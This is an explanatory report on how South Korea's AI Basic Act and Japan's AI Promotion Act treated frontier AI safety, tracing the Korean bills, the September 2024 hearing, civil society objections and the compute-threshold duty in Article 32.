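# Frontier AI safety in the making of South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

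## The two laws, the two parliaments and the question of frontier AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act are the two countries' first general laws on artificial intelligence. South Korea's National Assembly passed the first on 26 December 2024, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the second on 28 May 2025. Both laws are mainly meant to build up a domestic AI industry, but they differ on the most capable systems. Article 32 of the Korean Act applies to any AI system whose training took at least a set amount of computation. The company behind the system must identify, assess and reduce its risks, run an incident-response system, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Japanese Act places no binding safety duty on the developers of such systems and contains no penalties.

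### What each law contains

The Korean Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause combines the protection of human rights and dignity with a better quality of life and stronger national competitiveness, according to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles (2025) shows how the Act is divided. Chapter II sets up a national plan, a national committee and a safety institute. Chapter III covers support for industry: data, start-ups, skilled workers and data centres. Chapter IV, on ethics and trustworthiness, contains the duties on companies, including Article 32. An amending act of 20 January 2026 added articles on research institutes and on help with the cost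 of AI products, but Articles 12 (the safety institute) and 32 kept their places (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

The sanctions in South Korea's act are light. The science ministry can order a company to correct or suspend its conduct, and the highest fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, both took part in these events and criticized them. In 2021, Park advised the ministry not to copy the European Union's approach.

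Japan's law is shorter, with 28 articles in four chapters. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), opens by describing AI as a fundamental technology for Japan's economy and society. Its stated aims are better lives for citizens and sound economic growth. The chapters cover principles and responsibilities, the measures the state will take, a national AI plan, and a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister. A one-page government summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, gives two reasons for legislating: Japan lags behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens are worried about it. It also states the ambition of making Japan the friendliest country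 in which to develop and use AI.

The Japanese Act does mention risk. Article 3 names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of AI misuse, but not mass casualties or loss of control. Article 13 has the government write guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 has it study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give guidance and advice. The nearest thing to an obligation on companies is in Article 7, under which businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for those that don't.

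### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies that made safety pledges at Seoul in 2024 defined it similarly, as highly capable models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by late 2026, so a law on frontier AI needs some way of updating which models it covers.

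Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties from the misuse of AI or the loss of human control over it. Korean policy circles knew the idea well while the Assembly was considering its bills. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a Korean software-policy institute, takes a list of dangers from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The list includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI that sets its own goals. It also includes mass unemployment, biased decisions and privacy leaks, which are serious but a different kind of problem. In both countries' debates, "AI safety" often refers to this second kind.

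Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a language model there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. South Korea later adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), together with further conditions. Training a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens (the word fragments it processes) takes about that much compute. A compute threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate the figure before anyone has tested what the model can do. But compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute.

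Korean law has two categories with confusingly similar names. *High-performance AI* is the common name for the systems that Article 32 covers, which are defined by how much computation went into training them. *High-impact AI* is defined by the field in which a system is used. Article 2 lists ten fields, among them energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and school assessment, and allows a presidential decree to add more. Some systems might fall into both categories, but a small program that ranks job applicants could be high-impact while far below the compute threshold, and a very large general-purpose chatbot could be high-performance without being used in any listed field. Providers of high-impact AI must, among other things, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible and have people oversee it, while Article 32 addresses risk across a system's whole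 life.

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and Park matches Article 32 of Korea's act to those rules. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* therefore overstates the difference when it presents the compute test as what sets Korea apart from the EU, which it describes as concerned with particular uses of AI.

### How a bill becomes law

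In South Korea, both the executive and members of the National Assembly may propose bills. A ministry proposing a bill must consult other ministries, publish the draft for at least 20 days as a rule, and submit any new burden on the public to a Regulatory Reform Committee. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the bill then goes through legal review, the cabinet and the president's signature before it reaches the Assembly. A member's bill avoids these steps. Park argues that ministries often leave legislation to members for this reason, citing an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6% of Korean primary laws. The Ministry of Government Legislation's drafting handbook, in its chapter *법률안의 국회심의* (2026), lists drafts by the government or third parties among the ordinary origins of members' bills, so the member named on a bill did not necessarily write it.

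The standing committee then makes most of the decisions. When several members have bills on one subject, the committee can replace them with a single text, called the committee alternative. The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee did this for AI in November 2024, merging nineteen bills. The committee does not usually focus on technology. Park describes it as caught up in party fights over the public broadcasters, with eleven former journalists among its twenty members and only three people from science or technology.

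The bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, whose formal task is to check every bill for clear wording and for conflicts with the constitution or other laws, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Legislation and Judiciary Committee is the 'Senate'*. This review is meant to cover legal questions rather than reopen the policy debate, but parties have at times used it to hold up bills they disliked, as a later article in the same newspaper recounts. The Assembly's last step is a plenary vote, which is mostly a formality. The president then has 15 days to send the bill back to the Assembly.

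In Japan the hard bargaining tends to come earlier, before a bill reaches the Diet. The cabinet submits most of the bills that become law. Officials draft these bills, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau checks them against existing statutes, and the governing parties vet them. In the Liberal Democratic Party, which led the government in 2025, a bill goes through a specialist policy division, then the Policy Research Council, then the General Council. Once the General Council approves it, the party expects its members to vote in favour. The cabinet then adopts the bill and sends it to the Diet.

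Each of the Diet's two houses refers the bill to a committee, where members question ministers and may hear outside experts. Committees can amend a cabinet bill, but often they leave the text alone and attach a supplementary resolution, a non-binding statement of how the government should apply the law. The opposition can use these resolutions to put a concern on the record without defeating the bill. The bill becomes law when both houses have passed it. Unusually, the governing coalition had no lower house majority in 2025, having lost it the previous autumn, so the AI bill needed some opposition votes.

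Because of this difference in timing, a safety duty can be removed from a Japanese bill before any member of the Diet has debated it. In Korea, that decision is more likely to be made in committee, while members consider competing bills.

In both countries, a "basic act" (*gibonbeop* in Korean, *kihonhō* in Japanese) lays down the principles for a field of policy, the responsibilities of the state and usually a duty to draw up a plan, and leaves much of the detail to other laws and decrees. It does not outrank other statutes. CSET translates the Korean term as "framework act", so the Korean law has two English names. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Korean Act and its limits in social security, finds that it combines the European concern for rights with the American concern for industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

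Japan's law does not have "basic act" in its title, but it is structured like one, and Article 1 ties it to two existing basic acts, on science and technology and on digital society. Laws of this type seldom bind companies directly, which may be part of the reason it does not set out developers' duties. It cannot be the whole reason, because South Korea's law is a basic act by name and still includes Article 32 and fines.

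### What the two governments had already promised

Both countries had already made commitments on frontier AI when their parliaments took up the subject. Japan held the 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that does not include South Korea, and in May of that year it launched the Hiroshima AI Process to negotiate common rules for advanced AI. On 30 October the G7 leaders called on developers to apply a new international code of conduct, in a statement archived by the G7 Research Group. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including those from weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves. The G7 agreed on the wider policy framework in December, according to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024). The code, the framework and the scheme for companies to report on their compliance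 are all voluntary. The reporting scheme launched in February 2025, according to *News & Updates* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

South Korea and Japan both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. In all, 28 countries and the EU signed it, including China and the United States. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and committed to cooperate on ways of testing them, but the declaration creates no legal duty to regulate.

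South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of the EU and ten countries, including Japan, adopted the Seoul Declaration. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the agenda had widened to include innovation and inclusion as well as safety, and all three words appear in the declaration's title. A government could therefore cite the summit to support a promotion law about as easily as to support a safety law.

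The most specific promises at Seoul came from the sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the terms reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, each company would assess its models' risks at every stage, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists two Korean signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and no Japanese ones. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

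The Seoul AI Business Pledge, made at the same summit on 22 May, is easy to confuse with the Commitments. In it, fourteen companies made broader promises about responsible AI, investment and services for vulnerable people. "The World and Japan" Database (2024) lists six Korean companies among the signatories: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. Four of these six were not among the original sixteen signatories of the Commitments, which include the promise to hold back a dangerous system.

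Park considers Article 32 to be in line with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and partly inspired by SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Like the company commitments, Article 32 requires risk assessment over the whole life of a system, but unlike them it does not require a developer to name a level of risk at which it would stop. Article 13 of Japan's Act provides for guidelines in line with international norms. The Hiroshima code is the obvious candidate for such a norm, but companies remain as free to ignore it under the Act as they were before.

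## South Korea, 2020 to autumn 2024: a lapsed bill, nineteen new ones and the expert hearing

The AI Basic Act was South Korea's third attempt at a general AI law, counting each term of the National Assembly as one attempt. In November 2019 Kim Kyung-jin, then an independent member, introduced an Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry, under which the government would have drawn up plans and supported companies. It lapsed with the 20th Assembly in May 2020. The National Human Rights Commission still published an opinion on the bill, according to a 2020 report in The Asia Business Daily. It warned of discrimination, surveillance and rights violations, and asked the Assembly to write human rights protections into any law that promoted AI. Most of the debate over the next four years also set industry against rights, and catastrophic risk did not fit either side's case very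 well.

### The bill that lapsed in May 2024

OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the present Act back to a first bill introduced in July 2020, soon after the 21st Assembly opened. More bills followed, and in February 2023 a subcommittee of the science and broadcasting committee merged seven of them into one.

A 2023 survey of pending bills by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향*, describes a bill dated 7 December 2022 as a promotion law that would write the principle of "permit first, regulate later" into statute. Companies could research AI and put services on the market freely, and the state would step in only where a problem had appeared. The exception was AI in high-risk fields, where providers would have to notify users in advance and take steps to make their systems trustworthy.

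The law firm's survey also shows members' other concerns in mid-2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. One bill would have made AI companies hand over their algorithms after a leak of personal data. Others would have required employers to tell job applicants about the use of AI, required labels on AI-made content, or banned the use of AI to rig opinion polls for election campaigns. All of these deal with a particular use of AI and a harm that people could already picture. One vivid case was the chatbot iLuda, which its maker withdrew within two weeks in 2021. *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) recounts that iLuda had made racist remarks and that its maker had trained it on private chat logs without the users' consent.

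The government had a strategic reason to want a light law. Shin & Kim reported a belief that the United States and China were pulling ahead, and that regulation-focused laws would put South Korea's "AI sovereignty" at risk.

The principle of permitting first suits frontier models less than any other kind of AI, because the state may act only after someone has been harmed. If a hiring program turns out to be biased, the state can order changes and the rejected applicants can seek redress, but such remedies can't make up for a disaster that kills thousands of people. The principle does have some merit, since regulators know little about products that don't exist yet, and a rule written too early may forbid harmless things and miss harmful ones.

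Kim Yun-myung (2024), a law scholar at Chonnam National University, criticizes the principle from a business perspective in *Regulatory Governance for AI Safety*. Kim points out that a company with no rules in advance cannot tell what the state will forbid later, and may lose a large investment if the later rule is strict or unexpected. Kim thinks companies can adapt to strict rules but not to unclear ones. Kim therefore proposes that the regulator set clear criteria beforehand, require a minimum level of safety before a product goes on sale, and tighten the requirements as the technology develops.

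The clause was removed from the 21st Assembly's bill after civil society groups objected, according to *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), a later joint opinion by four of them. The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported a complaint by People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a large watchdog group, that the Assembly's proceedings had amounted to the chair putting the bill on the agenda and a few rounds of questions.

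South Korea elected a new Assembly on 10 April 2024, and under Korean law any bill still pending when the old Assembly's term ended on 29 May would lapse. On 16 April the science ministry convened a group of legal experts, part of a council set up to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The group reviewed the European Union's AI Act, and the ministry used the meeting to urge the outgoing Assembly to pass the pending bill, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*.

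The bill had no penalties for companies that ignored their duties. Six groups criticized this on 20 May, the day before the AI summit opened in Seoul, in the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. They quoted the ministry's explanation that excessive regulation could hold back the industry, and called it contradictory because the ministry was also saying that the country had to prevent the abuse of deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos made with AI). They asked the next Assembly for a law that would control AI's dangers in practice.

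Nine days later the term ended without a floor vote, and the bill lapsed. South Korea had just hosted a summit on frontier AI safety but had no AI law and no pending bill.

### What the new bills said about frontier AI

Members of the 22nd Assembly started again at once. Ahn Cheol-soo, a software entrepreneur turned politician, filed an AI bill that was the 53rd bill of any kind in the new term. Ten AI bills were pending by late September, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), and eleven at the end of October. The committee ultimately merged nineteen. Five came from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Members wrote all nineteen during the new term, in about six months, although Lee writes that the Assembly debated and merged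 them over four years.

The four groups' joint opinion compares the eleven bills pending on 31 October clause by clause, and the bills share many ideas and much of their wording. Eight of the eleven define high-risk AI in similar terms, with a list of fields much like the one in the final Act. The same eight give providers in those fields nearly the same duties: a risk management plan, records, explanations of results as far as technically possible, protection of users, and human oversight.

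The bills differ more on powerful general-purpose models. The table sets out the clause in each bill that comes nearest to frontier safety.

| Bill's sponsor | Nearest clause to frontier safety | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong Jeom-sik (ruling party) | Safety duty for generative AI | Covers only AI that generates content; no penalty |
| Kim Woo-young (opposition) | Providers of high-risk general-purpose foundation models report on training data, safety tests and cybersecurity | Reporting only; no penalty |
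| Kwon Chil-seung (opposition) | Ban on certain kinds of AI, with penalties | Leaves the kinds to a later decree |
| Cho In-cheol (opposition) | Emergency stop for AI products | Nothing specific to general-purpose models |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, Min Hyung-bae, Han Min-soo, Bae Joon-young, Lee Hoon-ki | None; only notices and labels for generative AI | Tells users that AI is involved, but does not make it safer |
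| Kim Sung-won, Hwang Hee | None | Hwang's bill requires risk assessment, but only for high-risk AI |
| Jeong Hee-yong, Lee Jeong-heon, Hwang Jung-a, Lee Hai-min, Chung Dong-young, Choi Min-hee, Cho Seung-lae, Lee In-seon | Not established | Missing from the four groups' list of 31 October |

Jeong's bill came close to the duty that the Assembly finally adopted, but it targeted generative AI, a category defined by output such as text, pictures or video. That category includes even a small program that draws cartoons. The groups pointed out the opposite problem, that a duty on generative AI might not reach a general-purpose model when companies use it to make predictions or decisions.

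Kim Woo-young's bill contained the most specific proposal on frontier models. It was the only one of the eleven to define a general-purpose foundation model, meaning a large model that other products build on. Providers of high-risk foundation models would have had to tell the state what data they had used, what their safety evaluations had found, and how they protected the model from intruders. They would also have had to report any serious danger they found, but the clause, as the groups describe it, did not oblige anyone to reduce that danger. Article 14 of the bill brought back the "permit first, regulate later" clause that the previous Assembly had thrown out, as did Article 11 of Kim Sung-won's bill.

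Kwon's bill was formally the strictest, because it would have banned some AI outright and punished violations. But Article 21 left the government to decide entirely which AI to ban, and the bill itself specified only the exceptions, which were broad. The groups thought this was the wrong way round. Their examples of AI worth banning came from the EU's law: social scoring, databases of faces collected from the internet, and live face recognition in public. A government could in principle have used Kwon's clause against a model that helps people make weapons, but nothing in the discussion suggests anyone had this in mind.

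Cho's Article 28 required an emergency stop for AI products. It is the only clause in the eleven bills that deals with loss of control in the literal sense, where people may need to switch a system off quickly. The groups supported it and wanted it among the duties for high-risk AI. Kim Yun-myung also thought that systems should have a built-in forced shutdown for when the system itself is at fault. An emergency stop is most useful for a machine in one place, such as a factory robot. It is much less useful for a model that thousands of customers reach over the internet, and useless for one that its developer has published for anyone to copy.

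Hwang Hee's bill distinguished AI developers from the companies that use their systems. It would have required developers of high-risk AI to assess whether it posed a serious danger to people's lives or physical safety, keep records that would let others trace faults, and strengthen cybersecurity during development. These duties are close to what one would ask of a frontier developer. But they applied only to AI in listed fields, so a chatbot with dangerous abilities could have fallen outside the bill.

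The bills' provisions on frontier AI did not follow the usual party division described by the Korea Times, in which the ruling party stressed industry and the opposition stressed trust, ethics and management systems. The only two of the eleven bills that provided for a safety institute, Jeong's and Ahn's, both came from the ruling party. The opposition proposed the reporting duty, the ban and the emergency stop, but also three bills (Min's, Han's and Lee Hoon-ki's) that required only notices and labels for generative AI. No party had a settled position on the most capable models, which may have made the later merger of the bills easier, since nobody had to give up a promise to voters.

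### The hearing of 24 September 2024

The Asia Business Daily reported that members of the two main parties had discussed the AI bills together only once, on 3 September, before the committee called in outside experts. The public hearing followed on 24 September and also covered bills on digital inclusion, which concern access to technology. The Korea Times called the hearing the first significant discussion of AI laws since the new Assembly convened.

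The hearing came during a national scandal. In August the country had learned that users of the messaging service Telegram, many of them teenagers, were sharing AI-made sexual images of people they knew. Most of the victims were underage girls. In September the Assembly made even viewing such images a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison. By Lee's figures, police received 921 reports of deepfake sex crimes between January and October and arrested 474 people. Around the time of the hearing, civic groups warned that a promotion law might neglect safety, and the newspaper gave deepfakes as the example.

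Press accounts name four experts. The fullest is The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Association, asked for three special exemptions to speed up innovation:

- Developers should be able to train AI on original personal data in a secure setting. The country already had a "sandbox", a scheme that relaxes rules for trials, but Choi said it mainly eased entry to a market and did not lift outright prohibitions.
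- Developers should be able to train on copyrighted works without asking first, and pay modest compensation afterwards.
- A licensing system should open up public data, with the company that trains on the data taking responsibility if personal information leaks out.

All three concern what goes into a model and would have made large models easier to train in South Korea. Choi also wanted the AI law to contain only basic principles that hold in every sector, with separate rules for each one. That approach works well for medical devices or loans, but it leaves a gap for general-purpose models, which belong to no sector.

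Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, spoke for industry. In July 2025 Bae became science minister, responsible for enforcing the law. Bae told the committee that many companies already followed their own ethical principles. LG, for example, used a red team, a group that attacks a company's own system to find its weaknesses, and was building a process to check training data for copyright and privacy problems. Bae argued that companies cannot neglect these issues because their survival depends on customers' trust. Bae wanted the law to set minimum standards, which the country would revise as discussion continued, and to regulate misuse rather than the technology itself.

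The argument from customers' trust is reasonable for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers or leaked data, but weaker for harm to other people. If someone used a model to plan an attack, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and the customers might have no complaint about the product. At the Seoul summit four months earlier, LG AI Research had signed only the broader business pledge, not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

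Ko Hwan-gyeong, a lawyer at one of the country's largest firms, wanted a Korean law that was compatible with foreign ones. Ko pointed to the definitions of AI in the EU's Act and the American executive order of 2023, and warned that a loose definition would make regulation too broad. Both texts also contained special rules for the largest models, so Ko's advice could have led the committee to consider frontier AI, but the newspaper reports only Ko's comments on definitions.

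Yoo Seung-ik, a research professor at Handong University and deputy director at PSPD, was the only critic among the four. Yoo accepted that promoting industry mattered but said the bills contained little regulation. In Yoo's view, a proper law would state exactly who has to comply, what each of them must do, and where people can complain when AI has affected them, and it would have effective means of enforcement. Yoo reminded members that the National Human Rights Commission had recommended an independent supervisor, and said the new presidential committee on AI did not amount to one.

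Vice Minister Kang Do-hyun answered members' questions for the science ministry, as a photograph in The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Minister Kang Dohyun Speaking at the Public Hearing* (2024) shows. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party, urged members to combine the bills into one. Choi was also among the sponsors of the nineteen bills.

The newspaper reports of the hearing don't mention superintelligence, loss of control or how soon much more capable AI might arrive. This is weak evidence that no member or witness raised these subjects, because a few hundred words on a long hearing leave out most of what people said. Only the official minutes could show whether anyone did.

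Researchers elsewhere in the Korean state were asking about them, so officials who wanted material for a law on frontier AI could have found it in Korea. In the same year the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded body, ran a survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024) compared the views of Korean and foreign experts. They answered questions about which danger most threatened humanity's survival and about practices that companies might adopt, including tests for dangerous abilities, a pause in training when a model proves dangerous, and advance registration of large training runs.

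Several witnesses assumed that the law should regulate what people do with AI, an assumption that matters a great deal for frontier AI. Kim Yun-myung defends it more fully, arguing that building a model is basic technology and that technology is neutral. The same algorithm can serve research or make deepfakes, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Kim concludes that the law should not regulate large language models themselves and should act only when a system or service built on one endangers safety. Kim adds that present AI does not seem to have anything like a will or to make decisions by its own thinking, so a human always initiates what it does.

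That argument is persuasive for most software, but less so the more a model can do by itself and the more kinds of harm it makes possible. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, every service built on it carries the same danger, and only the developer can test for it before any of those services goes on sale. A rule on uses also works only if the state finds the misuse in time. And if a system escapes its operators' control, there may be no misuse to punish.

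### The four groups and the ministry

On 31 October, four groups on the other side of this dispute submitted a joint opinion to the Assembly: Minbyun's digital information committee, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and PSPD. MLex reported the submission the next day in *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety* (2024). The groups' earlier opinion, issued on 1 July, had dealt mainly with Jeong's bill, and the new one covered all eleven bills.

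They wanted the law to name general-purpose AI explicitly and to place duties on its developers. They noted that the EU and the United States both required adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for the riskier general-purpose models. The joint opinion proposed that South Korea impose a safety duty on providers of general-purpose AI that posed large risks to society and exceeded "certain criteria", which it did not specify. Providers would also have to publish a summary of their training data, so that authors and people whose personal information was in it could defend themselves.

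The groups' second complaint was about enforcement, since none of the eleven bills would have punished a provider of high-risk AI for ignoring its duties. Apart from standard clauses on officials and leaked secrets, the comparison lists penalties in only three bills. Kwon's would have punished the use of banned AI, and Bae Joon-young's and Lee Hoon-ki's would have punished anyone who misused the name of the planned AI policy centre. Three other bills would have let the science minister recommend that a company comply, which the groups welcomed but thought too weak.

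They also objected to the choice of regulator. Every bill assumed that the science ministry would run the law, but the groups considered it too committed to the industry, with too little expertise or interest in safety and human rights. They thought a new law was worth having only if it protected people, since the ministry already had a legal basis for promoting AI in an older statute and a planned 2025 budget of about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation.

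The groups described present-day dangers. KB Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 call centre workers at once after bringing in an AI service in December 2023. A month earlier, an industrial robot had fatally crushed a worker it mistook for a box. Public bodies were hurriedly adopting chatbots. The opinion does not cover AI escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Even so, its proposal for general-purpose AI would have required more of frontier developers than any of the eleven bills, since the groups wanted specific duties, penalties and an independent authority. They based this position on a concern for rights and did not rely on forecasts about future AI.

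The main source for the science ministry's answers is its critics, who quote them to rebut them. In May the ministry said that excessive regulation could hold the industry back. In the October opinion it also argued that the country was still at an early stage of adopting AI and should keep regulation to a minimum, and that penalties would first need a social consensus.

The groups replied to the second argument by asking why the penalties needed a consensus when the rest of the law did not. But they conceded to the ministry that the duties in the bills, such as preparing a "user protection plan", were so vague that it would be hard to attach penalties to them, and that the Assembly might need a longer public debate to write better ones. Kim Yun-myung, who wanted to leave models unregulated, agreed that rules should be definite. Kim also doubted that the certification schemes in the bills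 would secure safety, because they set no specific standard and made no company liable for a dangerous product.

On the first argument, the two sides were partly talking about different things, because the ministry was thinking of Korean companies that had yet to build up a market, while the groups were thinking of people whom AI already affected. Neither point settles what to do about frontier models, most of which came from American companies and were available in South Korea regardless of how developed the domestic industry was.

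### Where the compute criterion came from

By December the merged bill contained a test that the groups' account of the first eleven bills does not mention. DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarised it as a "threshold of cumulative computational usage for training", with the figure to be set by presidential decree. The duties attached to the test became Article 32.

It is unclear who first proposed the test. The merged bill is the earliest known Korean legislative text to contain it, and three origins are possible.

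One is Jeong's bill. The merged bill kept its title, adding only the word "basic", which suggests that the drafters started from it. They may have kept its safety duty and replaced "generative AI" with a measure of scale. The groups' comparison gives only the heading of Jeong's clause and a brief comment, so the clause may already have contained the compute test.

The test may also have come from one of the eight bills missing from the October list, or from the ministry during the committee's work. The ministry added an article on investigations on the day the subcommittee approved the text, so it could have added others.

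Rules and bills abroad already used training-compute thresholds. The American executive order of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's SB 1047, which Park links to Article 32, also used 10²⁶, along with a cost test. The governor vetoed it five days after the hearing in Seoul.

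The date of the Korean proposal matters more than its author. If the test was in Jeong's bill from June, members had five months to ask what figure to choose and whether compute was a good measure of danger. If it first appeared in November, the experts at the hearing and the four groups had no clause on compute to consider.

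## South Korea, November 2024 to January 2025: the merged bill and its passage

On 13 November 2024, two weeks after the four civil society groups submitted their opinion, the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on an AI Basic Act. Eight days later, the bill subcommittee of the science and broadcasting committee approved a single text merged from nineteen bills. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* described this as the end of a stalemate and the law as likely to pass within the year.

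The subcommittee approved the AI bill together with the repeal of a 2014 mobile phone subsidy law that critics blamed for smaller discounts. Both parties wanted the repeal, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, had personally called for it. The only party dispute in the newspaper's account was over phones, when Park Chung-kwon of the ruling People Power Party complained that a companion bill created stronger regulation than the law it was meant to replace. The AI bill and the repeal, a popular consumer measure, later reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and the floor on the same days.

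The full committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill's contents were still not public that day. In *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval*, Choonsik Yoo (2024) wrote for the news service MLex that the law was expected to leave out high-performance foundation models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

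That is hard to reconcile with the Act, because Article 32 applies to systems above a compute threshold, and such a test can only be meant for very large models. The MLex report may have been wrong, or it may have reflected an expectation that the government would set the threshold above any model then in use. The bill allowed this because it left the figure to a presidential decree. The text may also have changed late in the process, but this is less likely because the next committee's formal task was to check the bill's wording and its consistency with other laws. Still, on the day the committee voted, a specialist reporter had reason to believe that the bill would not cover frontier AI.

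### What the merger kept and dropped

The table compares the eleven bills that the four groups reviewed in October with the merged bill as Shin & Kim summarized it after the final vote. It leaves out the eight bills missing from the groups' review, so some of the proposals may have had more sponsors than it shows.

| Proposal | In the eleven bills | In the merged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain kinds of AI | One (Kwon Chil-seung) | Dropped |
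| Duties on providers of high-risk AI | Eight, in nearly the same words | Kept, under the name "high-impact AI" |
| Penalty for breaching those duties | None | Fine for disobeying a ministry order |
| Safety reports on foundation models | One (Kim Woo-young) | Dropped; Article 32 covers systems above a compute threshold |
| Safety duty for generative AI | One (Jeong Jeom-sik) | Only notices and labels for generative AI as such |
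| Emergency stop for AI products | One (Cho In-cheol) | Dropped |
| User's right to object to or refuse high-risk AI | One (Hwang Hee) | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | One (Lee Hoon-ki), as a duty to make an effort | Kept, still as a duty to make an effort |
| Safety institute | Two (Ahn Cheol-soo, Jeong Jeom-sik) | Kept |

The Asia Business Daily attributes the removal of the ban to industry's worry about excessive regulation. Dropping it gave up little, because Kwon's bill had left the government to decide what to forbid. In October, the groups had answered the argument that AI was too young for bans. They wrote that once a company has built a product, it will fight any attempt to forbid it, and that letting companies develop things the state may later prohibit does not help the industry. This also applies to frontier AI, because the developer of a very large model has spent most of its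 money by the time anyone can test the result. The Act leaves companies free to build any kind of AI, whatever the tests show.

The change from "high-risk" to "high-impact" came with a new definition but left the duties much the same, so the newspaper was mistaken in calling them a new responsibility. Nine of the eleven bills had used the phrase "high-risk area AI", meaning AI in a listed field. The groups objected that a program is not dangerous merely because it is used in a dangerous field, and that the law should target systems that are themselves high-risk. The Act answers this objection by requiring that a system both belong to a listed field and be likely to seriously affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The second requirement also gives a company another ground for arguing that the duties don't apply to it.

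The list of fields changed a little. The groups had named gaps including school assessment, elections, immigration decisions, and AI that armies and intelligence agencies use for spying or for operating weapons. The Act includes school assessment. Instead of covering the military and intelligence uses, the merged bill exempted AI for defence and national security, and this exemption became the main subject of dispute in December.

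On penalties the merged bill was stricter than the bills it replaced. Shin & Kim list three breaches that can bring a fine:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI;
- failing, as a foreign company above a certain size, to appoint a representative in South Korea;
- disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation.

A developer that ignores Article 32 can therefore be fined only if the ministry investigates, finds a violation and issues an order, and the developer then disobeys that order. Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet (2025), one of the four groups, counted insufficient penalties among the Act's main faults, along with the missing bans, the narrow scope of the rules on high-impact AI and weak remedies for the people whom AI affects. Enforcement was nevertheless the part of the law that had grown since the October bills.

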